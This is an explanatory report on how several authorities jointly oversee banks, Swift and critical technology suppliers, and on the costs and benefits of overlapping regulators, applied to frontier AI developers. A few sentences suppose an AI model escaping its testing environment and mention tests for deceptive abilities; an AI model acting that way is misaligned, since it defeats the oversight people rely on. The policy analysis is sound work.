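Most colleges are only for discussion, and each member uses its own powers as it sees fit. But in the EU, supervisors must try to reach a joint decision on how much capital the group and each of its subsidiaries need.

Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The law sets a minimum, and supervisors add a requirement for risks that the minimum doesn't cover well enough. This addition averages 2.1% of risk-weighted assets in the EU, according to *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), a yearly report by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which promotes consistent supervision across the EU.

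Article 113 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), as amended in 2019, sets out the procedure. The home supervisor sends the other supervisors a report on the group's risks, and they have four months to agree. They must give the bank their full reasons, and they normally update the decision every year. If they disagree, any of them can have the home supervisor ask the EBA for advice. Any of them can also refer the dispute to the EBA before the four months are over. The EBA then has one month to decide, and the supervisors must wait for its decision and follow it.

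If the supervisors fail to agree and nobody refers the dispute, the home supervisor decides for the group as a whole and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary it oversees. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 710/2014* normally gives them one more month to issue these decisions in writing.

Suppose the home supervisor wants a Hungarian subsidiary to hold an extra 2%, while the Hungarian supervisor wants 3% because the subsidiary's customers often fall behind on their loans. The home supervisor may persuade the Hungarians that 2.5% is enough. If it doesn't, and neither side takes the dispute to the EBA, the subsidiary must hold the extra 3%. The Hungarian supervisor therefore has much more power than a data protection authority that disagrees with the Irish regulator about Meta, because that authority can only object and hope that the joint board takes its side.

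Disputes seldom reach a binding EBA decision. The EBA's *Mediation* page lists only two, and neither concerned capital. In 2018 the EBA settled a dispute between the EU's Single Resolution Board and Romania's central bank over plans for the possible failure of two banking groups (A&O Shearman, *European Banking Authority Mediates Disagreement on Two Cross-Border Banking Groups' Resolution Plans*, 2018). The other decision, in 2023, concerned a dispute between the Spanish and Belgian funds that protect people's deposits. Supervisors may find it easy to agree on capital, but a host supervisor also has little reason to fight when it can set the local subsidiary's requirement itself, and the EBA settles some disagreements informally.

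The EU has also tried to connect colleges with other authorities. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025), the home supervisor invites observers, including the lead anti-money-laundering authority and supervisors from non-EU countries where the group has a significant presence. Non-EU supervisors must keep information as confidential as EU law requires. College members must also agree in writing on what would count as a seriously harmful event at that bank and what they would tell one another if one happened.

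### What supervisors think of their colleges

The Basel Committee has twice asked supervisors how well colleges work. The first review, *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015), concluded that colleges were improving and that trust between members mattered at least as much as legal arrangements. Many banks complained that they heard too little about what colleges had discussed.

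The second review, in 2017, was also positive. Supervisors reported sharing more information since 2015 and said that most of it was relevant. The vast majority of home supervisors organised a joint risk assessment, which ranged from a discussion at the yearly meeting to a full review of the bank. Home supervisors found the hosts' contributions useful, especially for learning how local managers applied the group's policies.

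But supervisors also described several obstacles. Some national laws prevented them from sharing confidential information, or they believed the laws did, and their memoranda of understanding could not override these laws. Supervisors hesitated to answer a request that didn't explain why the information was needed. They used different accounting rules and different methods for rating risk, which made their assessments hard to combine. Preparing a college took a lot of staff time, most of it at the home supervisor.

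Home supervisors were happier with colleges than host supervisors were. When the Basel Committee asked about the amount and type of information members shared, home supervisors more often chose "strongly agree", and hosts more often chose "agree". Hosts wanted more detail about the group as a whole. They were also unsure how much their contributions influenced the final assessment, and some didn't know why a home supervisor had or hadn't invited them.

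The supervisors were rating their own work, and the home supervisors were rating meetings they had organised. Host supervisors had less reason to flatter the organiser, so their answers are more informative. But a supervisor can find a college useful even if it doesn't make the bank safer.

### What the EBA saw

In 2022 the EBA introduced four indicators of a good college, covering cooperation, meetings, documents and planning. Under the cooperation indicator, members should carry out at least one joint activity a year. The following year the EBA had all EU colleges assess themselves, according to its *Supervisory Convergence 2024* (2025). The colleges mostly produced good documents and kept to their yearly cycle, but they could have shared more early warnings and worked together more outside the official meetings. The EBA asked eight of them for an improvement plan. Five delivered one, and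 the other three did not because their banks were restructuring.

EBA staff also sit in on some colleges. In 2025 they followed six closely and attended nine meetings, five entirely online. They judged cooperation to be good overall, but the home supervisor often did most of the sharing and challenging. Papers sometimes arrived only shortly before a meeting. Members still tended to go through the bank subsidiary by subsidiary, although the EBA wanted them to discuss each major risk across the whole group. In some colleges, members settled parts of the joint decision mainly in writing and hardly discussed the proposed capital figures at the meetings about the group's risks.

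These observations are better evidence than a questionnaire, though six colleges are a small sample. The EBA chose them partly because it thought they could improve, so they may be worse than average. But the EBA also has a legal duty to promote colleges and comments on their written agreements, so it is not a neutral observer. Its complaints about passive hosts and one-sided discussion match what hosts told the Basel Committee eight years earlier, which suggests that the problem doesn't go away with practice.

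### Measuring the effect on banks

*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) is the best attempt to find out whether supervisory cooperation makes banks safer. It concludes that cooperation generally does, but that smaller international banks benefit more. The figures below come from the working-paper version.

Beck and colleagues searched supervisors' websites and official documents for agreements between 93 countries from 1995 to 2013. That gave them 4,278 pairs of countries, of which 522, or about 12%, had an agreement by the end. They could identify the type of agreement for 441 pairs:

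| Closest form of cooperation | Pairs of countries in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Memorandum on sharing information and on-site inspections | 142 |
| Supervisory college | 220 |
| Memorandum on managing a crisis | 51 |
| Shared supervisor above the national ones | 28 |

They then studied 197 banks with foreign subsidiaries. For each bank and year, they calculated the share of the bank's foreign assets held in countries whose supervisors had such an agreement with its home supervisor. The average was 0.6.

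This score differs between banks from the same country, because they have subsidiaries in different places. It also changes when supervisors sign new agreements. The economists could therefore compare each bank with itself over time, while allowing for worldwide trends and for changes in the bank's size, capital and bad loans. If they had only compared countries, they might have mistaken the effects of, say, a richer economy for the effects of cooperation.

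They measured safety with the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from losing all its capital:

Z-score = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1% on its assets and has capital worth 8% of them, and its return typically varies by 0.5 percentage points from year to year. Its Z-score is (1 + 8) ÷ 0.5 = 18, so its return would have to fall by 18 times its usual variation to wipe out its capital. If the variation fell to 0.4 points, the score would rise by 25%, to 22.5.

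That is close to the effect the economists found. When a bank's cooperation score rose by 0.445, one standard deviation, its Z-score rose by 24%. Among the smaller half of the banks, the increase was 53%. Among the larger half, there was no significant effect. (They worked with the logarithm of the Z-score and read the change in it as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 27% and 70%.)

When supervisors cooperated, the smaller banks' profits became steadier, which suggests that these banks took fewer risks with their loans and investments. They did not hold more capital or earn more. This pattern is plausible because a distant supervisor can easily check a bank's capital but not the quality of its loans, so a local colleague can help most with the loans. The effect came from the small banks with a larger share of their assets abroad, as one would expect if cooperation between countries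 caused it.

### How far to trust the result

Cause and effect could still run the other way, for instance if supervisors sign agreements because they are worried about a bank. Beck and colleagues therefore predicted which countries would cooperate from how similarly they voted in the United Nations General Assembly, since a single bank can hardly influence those votes. They also used each bank's subsidiaries at the start of the period, in case banks had moved in response to the agreements. The effect on smaller banks was larger with these changes, but it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Countries that vote alike may also grow closer in trade and law, which could steady their banks too. Beck and colleagues wrote that they could not conclusively prove a causal link.

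Their study also measured agreements only on paper, so a college that meets every month counts the same as one that barely exists. The main results count any agreement, from a simple memorandum to a shared supervisor, and therefore support supervisory cooperation in general more than colleges in particular. The data end in 2013, a year before the Basel Committee revised its principles, so they can't show whether better-run colleges do more good. A steadier Z-score is also only an indirect sign of safety, since few international banks fail.

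### Why the largest banks did not benefit

The economists offered two explanations. A government may be unwilling to let a very large bank fail, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to listen to its supervisors, however well those supervisors cooperate. Very large banks are also harder to understand. When they divided the banks by number of subsidiaries, the economists found that cooperation helped only those with few, so they thought complexity mattered more than size. But the largest banks usually have the most subsidiaries, so this test can't separate the effects of size and complexity very well.

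Beck later added a third explanation, based on a 2025 study with the same colleagues: large banks have more opportunities to move risky business to countries outside the agreements. The three explanations call for different remedies. More expert staff would help with complexity, and bringing more countries into the agreements would help with risk-shifting, but neither would make a government willing to let a giant bank fail.

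### What carries over to a frontier developer

A college for OpenAI would lack much of what a bank college takes for granted.

| | Large international bank | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Home authority | Supervises the whole group and can inspect it | No US authority supervises the whole company; federal testing is voluntary |
| Permission to operate | Needs a licence, which the authorities can withdraw | No general licensing law, though export controls or EU orders can restrict a model |
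| Measure of risk | Capital and liquidity ratios based on international standards | No agreed measure; test results can change with the set-up |
| Past data | Decades of regular reports | A few years of tests, company reports and, recently, incident reports |
| Local business | Subsidiaries with their own accounts and customers | Much the same models in every country |

The weak home authority is probably the most serious problem. Beck and colleagues found that cooperation worked better where supervisors were strict, especially in the bank's home country, and more than twice as well where outside auditors had to check the banks' accounts. Neither California's authorities nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation supervises OpenAI the way a bank supervisor oversees a bank. If one of them chaired a college, it might have little to share beyond what the company had chosen to give it.

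Foreign authorities would also have less information to share than host supervisors do in banking, who know things about local borrowers that the home supervisor doesn't. OpenAI's training records and safety tests are mostly at the company, so a British or Irish official has no comparable local records to inspect. Hosts could contribute complaints, reports of local incidents and tests in their own languages, but most of the information would have to come from the home authority or the company. Hosts already play a minor part in many bank colleges, even though they have more to contribute there.

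It is hard to tell which half of the bank sample a frontier developer resembles. It has far fewer subsidiaries than a global bank, so supervisors should be able to understand its corporate structure. They may struggle with its models, which even their makers don't fully understand. A government that regards a developer as vital to national power may also hesitate to restrain it, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail.

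A joint decision would also be harder to reach. Bank supervisors who disagree over whether to set a capital requirement at 2% or 3% can settle on 2.5%. Authorities can't split the difference in this way on whether a model is safe enough to release, although they could compromise on safeguards or on who gets access first. They would also need to decide faster. A yearly meeting followed by four months of negotiation is workable for reviewing a bank's balance sheet, but an AI developer may release several models in that time.

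The EU's anti-money-laundering colleges may be a closer comparison than the colleges that set capital requirements, because they too examine a company's internal controls and have no single ratio to agree on. The EBA's *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025) explains that they bring together the authorities that supervise a financial firm operating in at least three member states. When it announced the report, the EBA (2025) said that the colleges exchanged information effectively but had yet to achieve a main aim, dealing jointly with problems that affect several parts of the same group. Nearly every serious problem at a frontier developer would be of that kind, since a flaw in a model reaches every country where the company offers it.

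Authorities could adopt some practices of bank colleges without licences or capital ratios. They could agree on one list of questions for OpenAI, inspect it together where their laws allow, and decide in advance which events to report to one another, such as a model breaking out of its testing environment. They would still need legal permission to share what they learn. Bank supervisors have spent decades arranging that permission, and the AI Office has it only in part.

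## How do authorities jointly oversee a single supplier that many countries depend on?

Some companies matter as much to the financial system as a large bank but need no banking licence, because they only sell services to banks. Authorities have set up two arrangements to oversee such suppliers jointly. One covers a single company, Swift, and the other covers 19 technology companies that serve the EU's financial sector.

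### Swift and its overseers

Swift runs the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, but doesn't hold money itself. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Goret and de Guzman) states that about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories use the network. *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025) records Swift's chief lawyer telling Belgian legislators that the network handles transfers equal to the world's yearly output about every three days. A long failure would disrupt trade almost everywhere.

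Swift is a cooperative that its users own, with headquarters in La Hulpe, near Brussels. Belgium's central bank, the National Bank of Belgium, therefore leads its oversight. The central banks of the G10, a group of eleven industrialised countries, agreed on this "cooperative oversight" in the late 1990s, and the European Central Bank takes part too. The National Bank's head of Swift oversight described their four working groups in Financial Forum, a Belgian finance publication:

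- the Technical Group does the detailed checking;
- the Oversight Group, made up of senior officials, sets the strategy and takes decisions;
- the Executive Group presents conclusions and recommendations to Swift's board and managers;
- the Oversight Forum brings in more central banks from the G20 countries, partly according to how much of Swift's traffic their countries account for.

The forum dates from 2012, according to Swift. Its members discuss the overseers' conclusions and priorities, but they don't take the decisions.

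A team at the National Bank follows Swift day to day and passes information to the other central banks. The National Bank has one memorandum of understanding with Swift and a separate one with each partner. Swift therefore deals mostly with one authority, and the other central banks depend on that authority to keep them informed.

The overseers set five "high-level expectations" for Swift. It should identify and manage its risks, protect its information, keep its service reliable, plan its technology carefully, and tell users what they need to know to manage their own risks. Swift largely chooses how to meet these expectations.

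Until 2026 the overseers relied on persuasion. If they thought Swift's backup systems were too weak, they could tell its board, but they could not fine Swift or order it to build better ones. Swift still had good reason to listen, because it is owned by banks, many of which themselves answer to the central banks that oversee Swift.

### The theft from Bangladesh's central bank

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank. They used its Swift connection to send 35 payment orders, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. Malware hid the orders from the central bank's staff. The New York bank carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. About $20 million of this went to Sri Lanka and came back after a misspelt name aroused suspicion. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, where most of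 it vanished through casinos.

The hackers attacked a customer's connection to Swift's network, not the network itself, and Swift regarded that connection as the customer's responsibility. The overseers' expectations mainly concerned Swift's own operations, so meeting them would not have prevented the theft. The customer, Bangladesh's central bank, belonged to neither the G10 group nor the wider forum, so it had no part in the oversight.

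In January 2015, thieves had already stolen about $12 million from an Ecuadorian bank, Banco del Austro, in a similar way. Swift later said that the bank had not told it about the theft.

Swift launched its Customer Security Programme in May 2016. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory security controls and 11 optional ones, and users had to declare by the end of that year whether they complied. Swift could report users that failed to do so to their national supervisors, and banks could ask to see one another's declarations before doing business. Since 2021, users have needed an independent assessment to support their declarations.

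The programme closed much of the gap in oversight without new legal powers. Swift set conditions for its customers, and national supervisors could follow up with the banks they already oversaw. The central banks put the programme on the forum's agenda, and in 2018 an international committee of central banks published a wider strategy for protecting the points where banks connect to payment networks.

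Outsiders can't tell how much of this the overseers caused, because the overseers work in private and Swift had strong commercial reasons to act. Thefts also did not stop at once, and hackers stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018. Persuasion worked after a scandal, when Swift, its owners and its overseers wanted much the same thing, so this is weaker evidence that it would work on a company that disagreed.

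An earlier episode showed how narrow the overseers' focus could be. In 2002 they learned that the US Treasury was subpoenaing Swift's payment records for terrorism investigations. They considered this outside their financial stability role and kept it confidential. Europe's privacy regulators found out from the press in 2006 and concluded that Swift had broken EU privacy rules.

### Belgium adds legal powers

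A Belgian law in force since January 2026 gives the National Bank powers to back up its requests. Its sponsor wrote in *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024) that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some financial infrastructures, though he did not name Swift as one. The overseers had last thoroughly revised their standards for Swift in 2005, long before the theft. Swift's lawyer insisted the law was not a reaction to recent events, according to Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, and the sponsor said Swift's management had been consulted on the text.

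The law applies to any provider in Belgium that handles at least a billion financial messages a year, averaged over three years. Only Swift does. The National Bank can demand any information it needs, inspect Swift's premises and read its board minutes. If it finds a problem, it sets a deadline for fixing it. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) lists what it can do after that:

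- charge up to €50,000 for each day of delay, to a maximum of €2.5 million;
- fine Swift up to 10% of its yearly turnover for a breach, or more if Swift profited from it;
- appoint a commissioner who must approve management's decisions;
- replace Swift's leaders, or suspend some or all of its business.

Suspending Swift's whole service would cause the very crisis that the overseers exist to prevent, so the milder measures are more credible.

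Only the National Bank holds these powers. It must use them to support cooperation with other central banks, and it must consult those banks before it issues general rules or guidance under the law. But the law gives them no vote on a fine. If Belgium hesitated to punish an important local company, the other central banks could only press it to act.

Goret and de Guzman expected the National Bank to designate Swift formally during 2026, after which all the new duties would apply. The law requires a two-tier board with independent members, and Swift has already changed its governance, announcing a 15-member Supervisory Board in October (Swift, 2026).

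### The EU's critical technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, mainly requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to protect themselves against cyberattacks and computer failures. But many of these firms use the same few suppliers, and no single bank can properly inspect a company like Amazon, so DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

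The EBA, ESMA (its counterpart for securities markets) and EIOPA (for insurance and pensions) share this work. To decide which suppliers are critical, they start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. DORA exempts suppliers already under the kind of central-bank oversight that applies to Swift.

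On 18 November 2025 the three authorities designated 19 suppliers:

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion (Digital Realty), Orange |
| Technology consulting and management | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
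| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

Google is the clearest example of a designated company that also develops frontier models, since the same group makes Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not designated, but banks can use their models through the big cloud services. DORA covers the security and reliability of what the designated companies sell to financial firms. An inspector could ask whether a bank would lose access to Gemini if a data centre failed, but DORA gives no general power to decide whether Gemini is safe to release.

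### From inspection to recommendation

Each supplier has a lead overseer, the authority responsible for the firms that hold the most assets among the supplier's financial customers. Banks hold so many assets that the European Banking Authority (EBA) leads for all 19 suppliers, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The location of a supplier's headquarters doesn't matter, so a supplier can't choose its lead overseer by moving.

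The lead overseer inspects the supplier with a joint examination team, made up of staff from the three EU authorities and from the national authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. A national cybersecurity authority may also join. A coordinator from the lead overseer directs the work. If a team visits one of Microsoft's European data centres, for example, French and German bank supervisors can examine the same records together instead of sending separate questions. This arrangement gives the EBA more experts than it employs, but it depends on national authorities being willing to lend them.

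The lead overseer can demand documents, interview staff and inspect premises. Outside the EU, it can inspect only with the supplier's consent and if the local authority doesn't object. DORA partly makes up for this by letting financial firms keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

After an inspection, the lead overseer consults a forum of national authorities and issues recommendations, normally within three months. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal. If it doesn't respond or its explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer makes this public.

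The lead overseer can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day the supplier fails to comply, for up to six months. A supplier with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in total. But the lead overseer can use these payments only to make a supplier provide information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done about the recommendations, not to make it follow them.

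National authorities put pressure on the supplier through its customers. Suppose the European Banking Authority advises a cloud company to separate its backup systems and the company refuses. National supervisors tell the banks that use the company about the risk, and the banks must take it into account. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it and, as a last resort, order it to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

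This threat is powerful in principle but hard to carry out. A bank may need years to move its systems to another cloud company, and moving in a hurry could cause the failure supervisors want to prevent. National supervisors could also make different choices, because the lead overseer can advise them but each decides for the firms it supervises. French banks might then have to leave a supplier that German banks can keep.

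Since 2026, the suppliers have paid for their own oversight through yearly fees based on their turnover. The EBA can therefore expand its work as it designates more companies, without asking governments for more money.

### The first results

Little is known about what the oversight has achieved. The authorities set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and planned inspections for 2026, according to PwC Legal. They are not known to have published any findings about an individual supplier.

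In June 2026, ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) announced the European supervisory authorities' first yearly overview of serious technology failures and attacks at financial firms. Firms reported 3,383 incidents in 2025, according to GRC Report's *DORA's First Incident Report Reveals a Financial System Tied Together*. Nearly a third began with a failure at a third party, and about a third affected more than one country. These figures support the case for overseeing suppliers jointly, but they can't show whether the oversight works, because the authorities designated the first suppliers for oversight only six weeks before the year ended.

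### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. These regulators can make binding rules for a supplier and order it to fix a problem, which the EU's lead overseer can't do. They can't fine it, but they can censure it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms. A critical supplier must itself report serious incidents to the regulators, whereas under DORA financial firms have the general duty to report.

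The British regime has been slower to start. In January 2026, a year after it took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and said it wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year. Making a minister's department responsible for designation adds democratic control, but it can leave regulators with all the necessary powers and no supplier to oversee.

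### What the two arrangements lack for AI

| | Swift | Suppliers under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Memoranda of understanding, with a Belgian law behind them since 2026 | EU regulation |
| Membership | National Bank of Belgium as lead, other G10 central banks and the European Central Bank; wider forum | EBA as lead for all 19, two other EU authorities and national authorities |
| Access | Information and meetings by agreement; under the new law, any necessary information and inspections | Documents, interviews and inspections; consent needed outside the EU |
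| Decision rule | Central banks seek consensus; the National Bank alone uses the legal powers | Lead overseer decides after consulting the forum; national authorities decide on action against customers |
| Sanctions | Persuasion; under the new law, fines, daily penalties and control over management | Daily penalties for withholding information or access; publicity; limits on customers' use |
| Funding | The new law lets the National Bank recover its costs from the companies it oversees | Yearly fees from suppliers |

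Swift's overseers all want payments to keep flowing, and the National Bank of Belgium, the central bank of Swift's home country, leads them. A privacy regulator, a consumer regulator and a security agency overseeing OpenAI would not share a single aim like this. They would also lack a home authority as strong as the National Bank, as would a college for OpenAI. Unlike Swift, OpenAI is not owned by its customers, so its owners have less reason to welcome demands for caution.

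DORA doesn't depend on the home country in the same way, but it works through regulated customers. A supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a cloud service, but most people and companies that use ChatGPT have no supervisor who could tell them to stop. A model can also do harm before it has any customers, for example by escaping from a test, and neither arrangement was designed to prevent that.

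## What does duplication cost, and would one regulator be better?

Supervisory colleges, examination teams and enforcement networks leave several authorities in place and help them work together. A government could instead give the whole job to one regulator. That would make sense if overlapping regulators cost a company a lot and rarely caught one another's mistakes.

### Measuring fragmentation

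The most detailed evidence on cost comes from American companies. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, found that when more federal agencies deal with the topics that matter to a company, its costs rise and its growth slows. Most of the figures below come from their 2022 working paper, and the published figures may differ.

The economists built their measure from the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of its rules, proposed rules and notices.

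1. **Topics.** A program sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, such as endangered species or health insurance, by finding words that tend to appear together.
2. **Agencies.** For each topic and year, the economists calculated what share of the words each agency had written. They squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1.
3. **Companies.** They ran the same program on each company's annual report to see how much of it dealt with each topic. A company's score is the average of the topics' scores, weighted by those proportions.

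If one agency wrote 95% of the words on a topic and another wrote the other 5%, the topic's score is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095. If each wrote half, the score is 0.5. Actual topics ranged from about 0.34, for investment companies, to 0.95, for freedom of information. A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to one scoring 0.4 would score 0.7.

The economists checked whether agencies pay attention to companies with high scores. More agencies named these companies in the Federal Register, which supports the measure. The companies did not name significantly more agencies in their annual reports, except in finance.

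### How large are the effects?

The economists then studied 60,573 annual observations of listed companies. They compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. They controlled for its size, the number of topics it dealt with and the amount of regulation on those topics. The table shows what followed a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score, with some of the paper's coefficients converted into percentage points.

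| Outcome in the following year | Change | Average, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overheads as a share of assets | Up about 1 percentage point | About 27% |
| Return on assets | Down about 1 percentage point | – |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation | – |
| Sales growth | Down about 4 percentage points | About 11% |
| Companies newly listed among close competitors | 0.67 fewer | – |
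| Close competitors in total | About 6 fewer | 26 (median) |

The effects on overheads and profit are modest and consistent with each other, since an extra dollar of overheads is a dollar less profit. The effect on growth looks too large to come from paperwork alone. It fell by almost half when the economists left out companies whose assets had changed by more than a fifth, so expansion or restructuring may explain part of it. But this exclusion also removes many of the companies whose growth varies most.

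Companies with higher scores also spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they could not tell which agency to lobby. That is a point in favour of fragmentation, because a company may find several agencies harder to influence than one.

### Inconsistency and repetition

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also asked whether repetition or inconsistency costs companies more. Their example of inconsistency was two pollution forms, one in metric units and the other in imperial. To compare the two burdens, they looked for topics on which agencies wrote most of their documents jointly. They reasoned that these agencies would rarely contradict each other, so any remaining cost would come mainly from repetition.

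For companies that dealt mostly with such topics, fragmentation affected overheads about a fifth less and return on assets about half as much. The economists concluded that inconsistency costs companies more than repetition does, and that conclusion remains in the published article.

The evidence that joint writing helps is weaker than the evidence that fragmentation is costly. Joint writing made no significant difference to productivity or sales growth, and the difference in overheads was only marginally significant. The economists also did not compare the requirements themselves. Agencies may write together on subjects where they already agree, in which case the joint document did not cause the agreement.

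Still, the conclusion is plausible for AI. OpenAI can send the same safety report to two authorities that ask the same question, but doing so won't resolve the conflict if they require opposite things of ChatGPT.

### What the study leaves open

Nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, and a scandal could both attract more agencies to a topic and hurt the companies involved. In a summary of the published article, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026) described two further checks. They matched companies with topics at random 1,000 times to see whether the result could be due to chance, and they dropped control variables to see how much the estimates changed. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't fully rule out that some trouble, such as a scandal, both attracted the agencies and hurt the companies.

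The score also measures which topics agencies write about, not what powers they have. Two agencies that write about banks may regulate different conduct, so there can be fragmentation without overlap. The study measures only companies' losses. If a second agency prevents a poisoning, the study includes the company's compliance costs but not the lives saved.

The results may not carry over to the richest AI developers. The data end in 2019 and cover only federal agencies, while much of OpenAI's regulatory overlap involves states and foreign governments. Large companies can also spread fixed costs over more business. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier AI, would treat a developer as "large" if it spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and "very large" at $10 billion, provided its revenue was also high enough. If overlapping safety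 rules cost any developer $50 million a year, that would equal 15% of yearly AI spending for a developer at the first threshold, but only 1.5% for one at the second.

The published article found that fragmentation made small firms in particular more likely to leave an industry. Duplication might therefore hurt OpenAI's smaller rivals more than OpenAI, and even protect it from them. But OpenAI can't solve every problem duplication causes by spending more money. Few of its employees know a new model well enough to answer a regulator's technical questions, and writing the same answer five times leaves those engineers less time to fix the model.

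### When does a second regulator catch mistakes?

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers build spare parts into a machine because any part can fail, and he thought governments should do the same. Each spare adds to the cost, but if the parts fail independently, the risk of total failure can fall much faster than the cost rises.

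Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of two regulators has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 20% × 20% = 4%, so adding the second regulator cuts the risk of missing the flaw by four-fifths.

In practice, two regulators often make the same mistakes. If p is each regulator's chance of missing the flaw and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

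Chance that both miss it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both regulators fail if their failures are independent. The second is the extra chance that they fail together because their failures are correlated. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

| Correlation between misses (r) | Chance that both miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
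| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 1, the second regulator adds nothing.

Relying on the same company's evidence raises this correlation, because neither regulator can find what the evidence leaves out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's safety report omits the one test that would reveal the flaw, in which case both regulators miss it. If the report does include the test, each regulator independently overlooks the flaw one time in nine. Each still misses it 20% of the time overall, but both now miss it about 11% of the time, which corresponds to r = 0.44. A third regulator reading the same report would lower the figure only to just over 10%. Even a hundred could not get it below 10%, but one regulator that ran its own tests could.

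By investigating jointly, the four Canadian privacy offices spared OpenAI repeated questions, but they all relied heavily on its account of how it trained its models. If that account had contained an error, their four separate legal analyses would probably not have exposed it.

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Ting argued that duplication can also reduce effort, because each agency may shirk if it expects another to do the job. If both regulators' miss rates rise from 20% to 40% as a result, then with r = 0.5 they both miss the flaw 28% of the time, compared with 20% for one diligent regulator. Two regulators do worse than one diligent regulator once their miss rates rise above about 31%.

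In Ting's model, overlap can help when agencies don't share the aims of the politician they answer to. It helps less, and can do harm, when one agency already shares those aims and would have worked hard alone.

Overlap can also produce more false alarms. If either of two independent regulators can block a model, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they block 19%. Landau's argument is therefore stronger for testing and investigation than for the power to veto a release.

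Some overlap may have little to do with safety. Using data on federal employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that officials were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise.

### Proposals for a single American body

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three frontier developers published plans for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release, and a single body to set standards and restrict dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They also preferred American leadership to differing state laws or rival national rules.

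Three AI company leaders disagreed about how much power the government should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under government supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

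Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal in July.

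Nguyen and colleagues supported the general idea but saw several weaknesses. They compared industry funding to banks paying agencies to rate the banks' own securities before the 2008 crisis. They warned that a body without guaranteed access would see only what companies chose to show it, and that allied governments would hesitate to trust an American body that the industry funds. Their remedies include paying for safety standards only with non-industry money and reserving seats for allied governments.

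A single regulator would also give companies only one body to lobby. The Next Web reported critics' fears of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a demanding certification process, which start-ups lack. The finding that companies lobby less when several agencies share a topic gives some support to the fear of capture.

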